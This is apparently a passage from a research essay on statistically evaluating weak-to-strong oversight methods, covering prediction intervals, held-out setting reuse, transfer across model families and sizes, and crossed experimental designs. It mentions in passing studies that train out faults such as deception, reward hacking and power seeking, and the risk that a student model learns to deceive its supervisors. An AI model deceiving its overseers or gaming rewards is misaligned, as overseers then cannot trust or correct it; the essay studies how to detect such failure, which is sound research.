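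The p-values differ because the five losses were larger than most of the wins. The Wilcoxon test ranks the 21 differences by size, ignoring their direction, and sums the ranks of the wins and the losses separately. Its p-value of 0.079 means the ranks of the five losses add up to about 75, an average of 15, while the wins average about 10. The sign test counts only the number of wins and losses, while the t-test uses the actual size of each difference. The t-test's p-value implies that the average gain was only about a quarter of the standard deviation across datasets. If that ratio is right, confirming the gain with 80% power would take around 100 datasets.

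Demšar generally recommends the Wilcoxon test over the t-test. The t-test requires roughly normal differences unless there are about 30 datasets or more, and one extreme result can dominate it. PGR often produces extreme results when the teacher is close to the ceiling. EleutherAI left some extremely low PGRs off the graph in another of its experiments. But a large loss would still hurt a method's users, so discarding its size can make a risky method look safe. It makes sense to report the differences themselves along with any test.

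Researchers should also choose the test before they see the results. Otherwise, someone who wanted the log-confidence loss to work could pick the sign test afterwards and report a significant improvement. This loss was the most promising of several modifications that EleutherAI tried, which introduces a selection effect. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of attempts. Counting only the three modified losses raises the sign test's p-value to 0.04, and counting one more attempt raises it above 0.05.

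### The average gain and the gain in the next setting

A method can have a clearly positive average gain and still do harm in many settings. A confidence interval covers the average. A prediction interval covers the gain in one new setting, so it has to include the spread between settings as well as the uncertainty about the average. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they combine trials from different hospitals, and a formula they commonly use is

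average ± t × √(τ² + standard error²)

with t based on J − 2 degrees of freedom. For an average gain of 0.20, an estimated τ of 0.25 and negligible run noise, the 95% intervals are:

| Settings tested | Interval for the average gain | Interval for the gain in the next setting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.11 to 0.51 | −0.67 to 1.07 |
| 20 | 0.08 to 0.32 | −0.34 to 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.15 to 0.25 | −0.30 to 0.70 |

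After testing 20 settings, researchers can be confident that the method helps on average, but they should still expect it to do worse than the baseline in about 22% of new settings. Testing 80 more would hardly change this figure, because it comes from real differences between settings.

Someone deciding whether to deploy the method on one new task needs the prediction interval, especially its lower end, because a loss could go unnoticed without correct labels. The average is enough for a developer who applies the method to hundreds of tasks, if gains on some make up for losses on others. They may not when a loss means that a model learned to deceive its supervisors. A user who trains only one student also needs a wider prediction interval, because results vary between training runs.

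*When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* points out that the formula relies on setting effects being normally distributed. EleutherAI's large losses suggest that this assumption can fail at the lower end, where it matters most. A simpler rule doesn't assume normality. If the new setting is comparable to J tested ones, the chance that it gives the lowest gain of all is 1/(J + 1). After 19 settings, there is a 5% chance that the next gain will be lower than any so far. With fewer than 19, even the worst observed gain is not a 95% lower limit. For the log-confidence loss, the rule's lower limit from 21 datasets is the method's largest loss in performance.

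Another option is a hierarchical model, which estimates the average, the spread and the result in every setting together. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, found that this gives smaller errors than averaging each dataset's results separately. The model can also directly estimate the probability that one method will beat another on the next dataset. *Time for a change* (2016) calculates such probabilities from 54 datasets in about three minutes on an ordinary computer.

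### Resampling 24 datasets

Chen and colleagues treat the 24 datasets in NextUnit-Bench, a benchmark on which agents build models of machine faults and wear, as a sample. They drew 24 times at random from these datasets, allowing repeats, averaged an agent's scores on the datasets drawn, and repeated this many times. The middle 95% of these averages is a bootstrap confidence interval. On the benchmark's 100-point scale, GPT-6 Astra scored 43.0 (interval 32.4 to 53.8) and GPT-6 Luna scored 30.8 (interval 19.4 to 43.1).

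When the researchers repeated whole evaluations, no agent's average moved by more than 1.2 points, even though scores on a single dataset sometimes swung by more than 30 points between runs. A 30-point swing on one dataset changes an average over 24 datasets by only 1.25 points, and swings in opposite directions cancel out. In a final test with one run in each of two or three held-out settings, the same swing would change the average by 15 or 10 points.

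Chen and colleagues caution that their intervals reflect variation across datasets, not across runs. In the model above, though, the intervals partly cover run noise, because every dataset's score contains some. They would not account for a disturbance that affects all the datasets in one run, such as a change to the agent's software.

The two agents may still differ in quality even though their wide intervals overlap, because most of the width comes from some datasets being harder than others for every agent. Subtracting two scores on the same dataset removes this shared difficulty. For example, giving Luna a toolkit for analyzing signals changed its score by +1.2 points, with an interval from −3.4 to +5.7, less than half as wide as the interval for Luna's score alone. A test of an oversight method should likewise analyze the method's gain over a baseline in the same setting, not its raw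 PGR. Even so, the toolkit's interval implies that the change in score has a standard deviation of about 11 points across datasets, so detecting a 5-point improvement with 80% power would take about 40 datasets.

### Related settings count for less

The formulas assume that settings are unrelated. NextUnit-Bench's 24 datasets cover only 15 kinds of equipment, with five datasets on rolling bearings and four on lithium-ion batteries. EleutherAI's 21 datasets include two versions of SciQ, with and without supporting evidence for each question. A method that does well on one will probably do well on the other, so the second adds little information.

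If J settings come in groups of m, and the correlation between setting effects within a group is ρ, they are worth only this many unrelated settings:

effective number = J / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a final test uses 20 datasets, five from each of four task types, and task type accounts for three quarters of the variance between settings (ρ = 0.75). The 20 datasets then provide as much information as 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.75) = 5 unrelated ones. A thousand datasets split evenly among the same four task types would be equivalent to only 5.3. The formula is slightly different for groups of unequal size, like those in NextUnit-Bench. If its datasets about the same kind of equipment had a correlation of 0.5, all 24 would be equivalent to about 14 unrelated ones.

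Treating related settings as unrelated makes a confidence interval too narrow. To avoid this, researchers can average the gains within each group of related settings and analyze the averages, or resample whole groups in the bootstrap. With four task types, either approach leaves four data points and a wide interval.

Researchers can't always tell which settings belong together. *SimBA* (2025) checks whether two datasets are related by predicting models' scores on one from their scores on the other. It treats the datasets as unrelated if none of its curves explains at least half of the variance. Researchers could do the same with the gains from oversight methods, but they would need results for many methods in every setting. Comparing scores can also miss a strong influence that the settings share. For example, Wen and colleagues used the same kind of teacher and student for mathematics and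 coding, so the difference between the two scores doesn't show how the method would do with other models.

### The objection that nobody samples settings at random

All these calculations treat the settings as random draws, but in practice researchers choose datasets that are public, familiar and need little compute. Boulesteix and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may search their favorite database first, and that it may contain too many small datasets or too many on one disease. In weak-to-strong experiments, researchers tend to choose settings in which the teacher does better than chance but well below the ceiling.

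One reply is that the calculations need something weaker than random sampling. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* applies predictions to new studies that are "sufficiently similar" to the existing ones, and defines similarity as exchangeability. Settings are exchangeable if, before seeing any results, nobody has a reason to expect a larger gain in one than in another. Users can judge whether this holds for their own task. It probably doesn't if the task involves long documents and the method was tested only on short questions.

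Researchers can partly check exchangeability against data. *STRABLE* (2026) ranks 445 ways of making predictions from tables that contain text, using 108 tables from eight fields. For seven of the fields, the ranking agreed with the overall ranking about as well as a ranking from a random set of the same number of tables would. The exception was food, where six tables with unusually varied product reviews put about 36% of the pairs of methods in a different order. Rankings from the third of the tables with the shortest text entries and the third with the longest showed almost no agreement. The overall ranking is stable, since two sets of 54 tables drawn from the collection disagree on only about 7% of pairs, but a user with long texts would still learn little from it.

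Another reply is that the calculations are useful even when the sampling assumption is too generous. A biased choice of settings usually adds error that the interval does not include. If an interval is already too wide to support a conclusion, as with 0.71 ± 3.0, a poorer sample does not make it conclusive, so the objection applies mainly to narrow intervals.

Researchers can also make the sample more like a random one by writing down what makes a dataset eligible, listing all the datasets that qualify and drawing the held-out settings from that list at random. They should then report every setting drawn, because leaving out awkward results introduces bias. Boulesteix and colleagues warn that some researchers exclude datasets with unusual results as outliers, although these datasets are part of the variation the study is meant to measure.

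The tasks for which people most need oversight methods have no correct labels, so no sampling scheme can include them. If a method works better on tasks that humans can already solve, its average gain on those tasks will overstate its gain on the others. Sampling more solvable tasks will make the estimate more precise but won't remove this bias.

### Reusing held-out settings

Held-out settings take a lot of work to produce, so a team will be tempted to reuse them after the final test. Suppose it tests ten equally good methods on the same ten settings and keeps the best. With τ = 0.25, each method's average gain has a standard error of 0.08, and the winner's gain will look about 0.12 too large if the setting effects are unrelated across methods. The bias can grow if the team uses each result to design its next method, because the new method then depends on chance features of those ten settings.

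Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed a way to reuse held-out data safely. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the data:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm calculates its average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two averages are close, the algorithm returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the held-out data roughly agree.
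3. If they differ by more than a threshold, such as 0.01 with some random noise added, the algorithm returns the held-out average, also with noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget is empty, it stops answering.

The noise makes each answer depend very little on any single held-out example, so the analyst cannot gradually fit a model to those examples. The number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the analyst does not overfit too often.

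In a method search, the search settings would replace the training data, and the held-out settings would replace the held-out examples. The guarantees would then depend on the number of settings, which is far too small. Even for a single question chosen in advance, such as the share of settings in which a method beats its baseline, a standard bound requires 184 settings for a margin of error of 0.1 with 95% confidence. For ten questions and a budget of one, the condition in Dwork and colleagues' main theorem requires about a million settings. This is a worst-case figure, but a team with 20 settings has far fewer than that. A search whose winners look 0.30 PGR better than they are would also exceed the threshold almost every time and quickly use up the budget.

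A simpler result from the same paper is more practical when there are few settings. If the analyst has learned only k bits about the held-out data, the probability of a misleading result on the next test is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be on fresh data. A team could hide the held-out PGRs and release only whether each method passed a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose a worthless method has a 0.5% chance of passing on fresh settings. After three earlier pass-or-fail results, its chance is at most 8 × 0.5% = 4%. Releasing the exact PGR in every setting would reveal far more than three bits, which would make the bound useless.

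A team that plans several searches can also split its held-out settings into batches and use a new batch for each final test. Splitting 40 settings into two batches of 20 raises the standard error of each test from 0.040 to 0.056.

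## Changing the model family, the model size and the capability gap

A final test can cover dozens of datasets and still use only one pair of models. When Wen and colleagues tested their methods on mathematics and coding, for example, they used the same models as in the search. Someone who adopts one of these methods will probably use a different student and supervisor, with a different capability gap between them.

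### What each change alters

Models from different families are trained on different text, often with different architectures, so they represent the same knowledge differently. This matters for methods that read the student's internal activations. One such method, CCS with evolution strategy, looks for a direction in the activations that separates better replies from worse ones. It can run on other models because it trains new probes across the student's layers and keeps the best-fitting one. But it will only work if the new model has such a direction and the teacher is right often enough to show which end of it means "better".

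Changing the model family also affects which mistakes the teacher and student share. In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected small models' wrong answers to about 15,000 mathematics questions. GPT-4o-mini sorted the errors into recurring types and wrote critiques of them. Larger models from the same family made the same types of errors in similar proportions. For Qwen2.5, this held from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The critiques also helped the larger models. The 72B model scored 59.2% overall on mathematics tests when its prompt included up to five critiqued wrong answers, compared with 56.3% when the prompt contained five correct examples.

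Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama models. In their main experiments, each family had its own collection of critiques, so the results show transfer from small models to large ones but not from one family to another. Similar proportions of errors also don't prove that two models fail on the same questions.

Shared mistakes help CritICL, because a small model's errors then predict a large model's. But they can harm an oversight method that treats a label as correct when teacher and student agree on it. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the teacher is right 70% of the time and the untrained student 80%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 6% of questions, and 90% of the labels they agree on are correct. If both are wrong on 15% of questions, only 81% of those labels are correct. A method developed on models whose errors rarely overlap may therefore do worse on a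 pair from the same family. Human supervisors belong to no model family, so a teacher and student from different families may better represent human supervision, although models also learn many human mistakes from text.

Changing the model size affects which abilities a method can use. A larger student usually gives better answers before any training, which helps methods that use those answers to correct the teacher. If the student is too small to judge the task at all, its answers can't help these methods correct the teacher.

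The capability gap limits how much a method can improve on the teacher's accuracy. When the gap is 4 percentage points, even a perfect method can add only 4 points.

Researchers can rarely change one of these on its own. A larger student normally has a higher ceiling, which widens the gap, and a student from another family is seldom exactly the same size. Some designs come close:

| To change mainly | Possible design | What may still change |
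|---|---|---|
| The gap | Train the same teacher on fewer correct labels | The kinds of mistakes the teacher makes |
| The student's size | Use a larger student from the same family, and a better-trained teacher to keep the gap constant | The quality of the labels |
| The student's family | Use a student from another family with a similar size and ceiling | How much the student saw of the task in pretraining |

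### PGR across different gaps

PGR divides by the gap, so it also divides every measurement error by the gap. For small errors in the three accuracies,

error in PGR ≈ [student's error − (1 − PGR) × teacher's error − PGR × ceiling's error] / gap

Suppose each accuracy has an independent error with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the PGR is 0.5. The PGR then has a standard deviation of 0.06 if the gap is 20 points and 0.31 if it is 4 points.

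Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, worked with gaps as small as this. They trained teachers on data from one source and had them label data from another. Their method, RAVEN, uses several teachers. The student trains first on examples where all the teachers agree, then on all the examples while learning how much weight to give each teacher.

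In one experiment, the models judged the sentiment of Amazon reviews by people whose reviews the teachers had not seen in training. The table gives accuracies in percent, with PGR in the last two columns:

| Teacher and student | Teacher | Plain training | RAVEN | Ceiling | PGR, plain training | PGR, RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and 8B | 68.17 | 68.60 | 71.14 | 72.15 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
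| Qwen 0.5B and 7B | 66.34 | 67.69 | 70.15 | 70.78 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 0.5B and 14B | 66.34 | 70.97 | 71.34 | 75.66 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

On the Llama pair, the gap is 3.98 points, so each additional point of accuracy raises PGR by 0.25, or 25 points on the percentage scale that Jeon and colleagues use. With the 14B Qwen student, each additional point raises PGR by only 0.11.

RAVEN had its lowest PGR with the 14B student but also its largest gain over the teacher, 5.0 points compared with 3.8 for the 7B student and 3.0 for the Llama student. Its lead over plain training on weak labels was about 2.5 points with each of the two smaller students but only 0.4 with the 14B student, where plain training already worked much better.

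The same experiment included six other methods. Their leads over plain training, in percentage points of accuracy, were as follows:

| Method | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | +2.54 | +2.46 | +0.37 |
| Co-supervised learning | +1.35 | −0.09 | +0.01 |
| Bootstrapping | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.97 |
| Average of three teachers | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Confidence loss | −0.41 | −0.57 | −0.15 |
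| Vision superalignment | −0.72 | −0.43 | −0.77 |
| Bayesian combination of teachers | −1.57 | −3.25 | −11.90 |

If plain training counts as an eighth method, co-supervised learning ranks second on the Llama pair and fifth with the 7B Qwen student. The exact rank on Qwen means little, because the second- to fifth-place methods are within 0.2 points of each other. But the loss of a 1.35-point lead is too large to be noise, because the method's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.14 points across repeated runs on each pair.

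The order changed even more between the two Qwen students, which had the same teacher. Bootstrapping fell from second place to seventh. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, is 0.81 between the Llama student and the 7B Qwen student but 0.48 between the two Qwen students. Near-ties make both figures uncertain. Still, a test on another family that used only students of about the same size would not have shown bootstrapping's drop.

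PGR and accuracy rank methods identically when every method has the same teacher and ceiling, but the rankings can differ when methods use different teachers. On the satellite image dataset FMoW, co-supervised learning reached an accuracy of 28.7% and a PGR of 0.13. RAVEN with three teachers was more accurate, at 29.5%, but had a PGR of only 0.10. Jeon and colleagues calculate each PGR from the average accuracy of the method's own teachers. Co-supervised learning trains each teacher on only part of the data, so its teachers were probably weaker and its measured gain larger.

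Averaging PGR across settings gives the most weight to accuracy gains where the gap is smallest. Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN improves on the best alternatives on text by 57% in PGR but by 1.4% in accuracy. RAVEN's average PGR across their five model pairs with shifted text data is 0.55, but dividing its total gain by the total gap gives 0.48.

Researchers should therefore report the accuracies of the teacher, the plainly trained student, the method's student and the ceiling for every pair. Readers can then calculate the PGR, the gain over the teacher and the lead over the baseline.

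In another experiment, Jeon and colleagues used GPT-2 to teach students from different families. Plain training had an average PGR of 0.30 with Qwen2.5 7B and 0.17 with Llama 3.1 8B, a student of similar size. Co-supervised learning averaged −0.70 with the Qwen student and 0.14 with the Llama student. Jeon and colleagues report only average PGRs for these pairs, not the raw figures, so a few tasks with tiny gaps could account for much of the apparently strong effect of family.

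The size of the gap also doesn't show why the teacher is weak. Plain training on ImageNet photographs had a PGR of 0.61 without a shift in the data. Jeon and colleagues then had the teacher label photographs with 19 kinds of distortion, and on 11 of them the student ended up worse than its teacher. A final test should therefore include teachers that are unfamiliar with the data as well as teachers that are simply small.

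### An attempt on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues tried one of their discovered methods, EM posterior, on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. They used Anthropic's training system and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. Their best version improved the held-out score by 0.5 percentage points, which was within the noise. EM posterior had a PGR of 0.78 in the search, so this test does not show how the winning method, with a PGR of 0.97, would have done.

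Without the teacher's score and the ceiling, nobody can convert the 0.5 points to a PGR. The 0.5 points would be a quarter of a 2-point gap but a fortieth of a 20-point gap.

EM posterior corrects the teacher's labels using the untrained student's margins. A margin is how strongly the student prefers one reply to the other across several wordings and both orders. The method turns each margin into a probability and combines it with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule.

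For example, suppose a teacher that is right 70% of the time prefers reply A:

- If the student gives reply B a 90% chance of being better, the probability for A falls to 21%, and the method reverses the label.
- If the student gives B only a 55% chance, the probability for A is still 66%, and the label stays.

With small margins, the method leaves most of the teacher's labels unchanged and amounts to little more than plain training.

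Wen and colleagues report that this is what went wrong on Claude, whose margins were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they asked the question badly. They had the model answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, and did not try scoring the replies by how probable the model found a longer continuation. If they are right, asking the question better could still make the method work on Claude.

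EM posterior may instead have depended on a particular match between the Qwen student and the search data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' ideas generally tend to have this kind of dependence. The production data may contain pairs that are harder to judge than those in the HelpSteer sets, which exclude pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. Claude's errors may also overlap more with its teacher's. If so, better questions might produce larger margins without a gain.

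The attempt changed the student's family and size, the dataset and the training system all at once, so its result cannot be traced to any one of them. It would help to run the method with Claude on the HelpSteer data and with the Qwen student on the production data. If Claude gains on HelpSteer, the production data probably caused the problem. If Qwen gains on the production data, the problem more likely lies with Claude or with how the researchers questioned it.

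The earlier failure on coding gives some support to Wen and colleagues' explanation, because it shows that a weak signal from the student can make such a method fail even when the model hasn't changed.

### Larger models in the August 2026 study

Chen and colleagues had more success when they moved their agents' remedies for ten faults to larger models. They chose one leading method per fault and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the one in the search. Four of the ten moves also changed the family:

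| Fault | Model in the search | Larger model | Size ratio | New family? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | Phi 14B | 4.7 | Yes |
| Deception | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | 4.5 | No |
| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B | 3.7 | No |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 2.7 | No |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2.0 | Yes |
| Social bias | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2.0 | Yes |
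| Prompt injection | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2.0 | No |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2.0 | No |
| Reward hacking | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2.0 | No |
| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B | 1.8 | Yes |

Chen and colleagues found that the improvement on the held-out benchmark carried over to the larger model in all ten cases. But they had already used that benchmark in choosing the method, so the Petri audits are better evidence. In those audits, the treated larger models scored as safer than the untrained ones for almost every fault and conversation length.

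One reason for this success may be that each method is a program that runs from scratch on every model. About three quarters of all the proposed methods build their training data partly from the model's own outputs. For instance, the winning remedy for deception collects the model's answers to neutral questions, then trains it to give the same answers under pressure. When the program runs on the 9B model, it can use that model's answers. A method with fixed training data or fixed layer numbers would not adapt to each model in this way.

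The results provide less evidence about model family than about model size. Even if methods failed on a new family 53% of the time, there would still be a 5% chance of four successes out of four. As in the tests on the smaller models, the only baseline is an untrained model. There is also no weak teacher, so there is no capability gap to vary.

Besides their search on GLM-4-32B, Chen and colleagues ran one directly on the larger Qwen2.5-72B, where the best accepted method scored 38.7 out of 100. These searches show that agents can make progress on models of this size, but they don't show that a method found on a small model would work on them.

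### Thousands of datasets on five other models

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger sample. It describes a search for small, ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behavior in some unrelated way. For example, a model trained on one dataset of answers to everyday questions responds to criticism with repeated apologies. The search trained only Qwen3-1.7B and produced 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviors.

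Ye and colleagues then trained five other models on every dataset: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B. They counted a side effect as transferring if the behavior became significantly more common than in the same model without the training. For 72% of the datasets, the side effect transferred to all five models. Over 90% transferred to the Llama models and 82% to Qwen3-14B, which is eight times as large as the model used in the search. The Llama models are from a different family than that model but much closer to it in size.

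Transfer also varied with the behavior. When the behavior was acting as if it were the nineteenth century, 85% of the datasets worked on all five models, compared with 55% when the behavior involved drunk driving.

Surprising effects transferred less often. Ye and colleagues asked three AI auditors to guess each dataset's effect from a list of behaviors. When the auditors guessed correctly, the effect transferred to all five models for 84% of the datasets, but when none of them did, it transferred for only 53%. Surprising effects may depend more on quirks of the original model. They may also be weaker and so harder to detect in any model.

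Some datasets did not reproduce their effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again, so some of the failures are not due to the change of model. A fair test would also retrain the original model on every dataset and compare its success rate with those of the other models. The measure is also lenient, since it requires a detectable effect but not one of similar size.

These percentages describe datasets with side effects, so they do not estimate how often oversight methods transfer. But the connection with surprise would be easy to check for oversight methods. Before a final test, reviewers could predict from each method's description whether it will work on a new model. If the methods they find hardest to explain also fail most often, those methods need tests on more models before anyone relies on them.

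### The gap that lies outside every test

All these tests involve tasks that people can score. The gap that matters most is between human supervisors and models that are better than any human, and no experiment has covered it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why this is a problem for tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers who train AI agents on easier tasks and hope that good performance carries over have to predict whether it will, because they cannot measure performance on the hard tasks directly. The same objection applies to oversight methods, since even results from a thousand held-out settings with known answers would have to be extrapolated to settings without them.

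Researchers can at least measure how a method's lead over plain training changes with the capability gap. They could run the search on model pairs with small gaps and keep the pairs with the largest gaps for the final test. If the lead holds steady or grows as the gap widens, that is some reason to expect it to persist at even wider gaps.

Such a test can show that a method's lead shrinks as the capability gap widens. RAVEN's lead on Amazon reviews fell from 2.5 points to 0.4 when a larger Qwen student widened the gap from 4.4 points to 9.3. On medical exam questions, its lead fell from 0.5 points to 0.2 when the gap widened from 1.9 points to 10.7. Two small differences are weak evidence of a trend. But if the lead on reviews kept falling in a straight line, it would reach zero at a gap of about 10 points, so someone who expects a gap of 20 should test RAVEN further before using it. PGR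 would be a poor measure of this trend, because it changes with the gap even when the lead in accuracy does not.

The reply is weaker as an argument that a method will keep working. Suppose researchers test a method in 20 unrelated settings. The capability gaps average 15 points, with a standard deviation of 8, and the method's lead varies between settings with a standard deviation of 5 points. At a gap of 15 points, the researchers can estimate the average lead to within 2.3 points with 95% confidence. At a gap of 40 points, the margin grows to 7.7 points, even if the trend stays linear.

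The trend might not continue, because a wider gap between humans and models may bring different problems, such as students that are very good at imitating their supervisors' mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, the measured gap also cannot exceed 50 points, however much more capable the student is, because a teacher that guesses scores 50% and a perfect student scores 100%. Researchers could plot results against model size instead, but they don't know what difference in size corresponds to the gap between a person and a superhuman model.

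Another reply is to avoid wide gaps. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps align a slightly more capable successor, in the hope that every step stays small enough for the current agents to handle. Each gap could then fall within the tested range, but both models would eventually be more capable than any in the tests. Researchers can partly check whether this matters by keeping the gap constant while making both teacher and student stronger.

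Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable on a general index of AI abilities (158 against 156). In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 had audit scores for ten known faults to guide it, so the experiment does not show whether it could have supervised the stronger model without those scores.

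A chain of small steps also has many points where an error can occur. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of an unnoticed failure, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents' errors may be correlated, because the agents share weights, training data and training processes. Agents that check another agent's work may then miss the same mistakes it did.

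## Which changes of setting matter most for transfer

The trial of EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4 changed the models, the dataset and the training system together. Researchers can separate such changes in a final test in two ways. They can start from a search setting and change one dimension at a time, such as the dataset, the model family or the capability gap, or they can use a crossed design, which scores each method on every combination of these settings.

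With three datasets, three model families and three task types, changing one dimension at a time takes 7 settings, while testing every combination takes 27. The full set of 27 shows the main effect of each dimension, which is how much changing it alters a method's lead over a baseline on average. It also shows interactions, in which the effect of one change depends on another.

Interactions can be large. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the student Qwen-14B on three question-answering datasets, each labeled by two different teachers. One of the methods they compared was a confidence loss like the one that EleutherAI tested. Its lead over plain training on weak labels, in percentage points of accuracy, was as follows:

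| Teacher | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | +1.4 | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | +4.3 | −3.7 | +1.4 |

Starting from SciQ with the Qwen teacher, switching to BoolQ raises the method's lead over plain training by 0.3 points, and switching to GPT-2 raises it by 2.9. With both changes, the method does 3.7 points worse than plain training, although adding the separate effects would predict a lead of 4.6 points. Random variation between training runs may explain part of this difference.

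The number of runs in a crossed design grows quickly as factors are added. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed 144 runs to cross six factors in a study of coding agents, even with one run per combination. They also had to analyze the results in eight separate parts, partly because a level such as "maximum effort" means different things for different agents. Capability gaps present the same problem, since a 10-point gap on chat preferences may not be comparable to a 10-point gap on mathematics.

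A Latin square needs only 9 of the 27 combinations. It pairs each dataset once with each family and once with each gap, and each family once with each gap. This is enough to estimate the main effects if the factors don't interact. If they do, the interactions can't be separated from the main effects.

### Splitting the variance in a method's lead

In a design that crosses datasets with model pairs, each lead has four parts:

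lead = average + dataset effect + pair effect + interaction

Suppose two methods have these leads over plain training, in percentage points:

| | Method A, pair 1 | Method A, pair 2 | Method A, pair 3 | Method B, pair 1 | Method B, pair 2 | Method B, pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 11 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Code | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Both methods lead by 5 points on average and by 11 on chat with pair 1. Method A's lead averages 9 points on chat, 5 on mathematics and 1 on code, so its dataset effects are +4, 0 and −4. Its lead averages 6, 5 and 4 points for the three pairs, so its pair effects are +1, 0 and −1. For chat with pair 1, the overall average and the two effects add up to 5 + 4 + 1 = 10. The actual lead is 11, so the interaction is +1.

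Squaring each effect and adding up the squares over all nine settings splits the variation:

| Source | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 96 | 6 |
| Model pair | 6 | 6 |
| Interaction | 4 | 96 |
| Total | 106 | 108 |

The dataset accounts for 91% of the variation in A's lead, so further tests of A should use more datasets. For B, the interaction between dataset and model pair accounts for 89%, and neither predicts B's lead well on its own. Changing one dimension at a time from chat with pair 1 would suggest that, on code with pair 3, B does 5 points worse than plain training, but it does 7 points better.

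With one run per setting, the interaction also includes run noise. If the noise in each lead has a standard deviation of 1 point, it adds about 4 to the interaction row on average, which would explain all of A's interaction but almost none of B's.

### Dividing the held-out settings between dimensions

A final test with D datasets and P model pairs, fully crossed, estimates a method's average lead with this standard error:

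standard error = √(σ_D²/D + σ_P²/P + σ_I²/(D × P))

Here σ_D, σ_P and σ_I are the standard deviations of the dataset effects, the pair effects and the interactions, with run noise included in the last. This extends the earlier formula, which treated all settings as a single sample. If σ_D is 4 points and the other two are 2 points each, 24 settings give these results:

| Datasets | Model pairs | Standard error (points) |
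|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.87 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.87 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.92 |

The dimension with the larger variance should get more levels. For a fixed number of settings, the best ratio of datasets to pairs is σ_D²/σ_P², which is 4 to 1 in this example.

If new datasets and models required no extra resources, using 24 settings, each with its own dataset and pair, would lower the standard error further, to 1.0. But this design could not separate dataset effects from pair effects. Researchers could therefore cross a few search settings first to find which dimension varies most, and use that to choose the held-out settings.

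They should hold out combinations as well as single levels, because each kind of held-out setting adds something different:

| Dataset | Model pair | What is new to the method |
|---|---|---|
| Used in the search | Used in the search, but not with this dataset | The combination |
| New | Used in the search | The dataset and the combination |
| Used in the search | New | The pair and the combination |
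| New | New | Everything |

Most users face the case in the last row, where both the dataset and the model pair are new. A method like B could pass one test on a new dataset with familiar models and another on a new model pair with a familiar dataset, yet fail in this case.

### Surface features or underlying structure

A variance split shows where a method's lead changes but not why. Transfer may depend on surface features such as the dataset or the model family, or the method may work wherever the structure it exploits is present. That structure might be a pattern in the data, or a student model's ability to separate questions it can answer from those it can't.

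If surface features matter, settings with the same dataset or family should produce similar leads, and every new dataset or family is a fresh risk. If structure matters, two settings from the same family can produce very different leads, and two unrelated datasets can produce similar ones. Researchers can compare the accounts by adding a measure of the structure, x, to the model:

lead = average + dataset effect + pair effect + β × x + remainder

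If the structural account is right, the dataset and pair effects should shrink towards zero once x is included. A stronger test is to change the structure while keeping the dataset and models the same.

### Overlap between easy and hard patterns

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) propose an explanation for why students outperform their teachers, based on the patterns in the data. Some examples contain only easy patterns, which both models can learn. Others contain only hard patterns, which the teacher can't learn. Overlap examples contain both easy and hard patterns.

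Suppose the task is to recognize negative reviews, and the teacher can detect insults but not sarcasm. The teacher correctly labels a review that contains both because it detects the insult. The student also detects the sarcasm and learns to associate it with a negative label. It can then recognize sarcastic reviews without insults, which the teacher labels no better than chance.

Shin and colleagues find overlap examples in two steps, neither of which needs correct labels. They first set aside the examples on which the teacher has low confidence, since these probably contain only hard patterns. Among the rest, they look for examples whose internal representations are most similar to those of the low-confidence examples.

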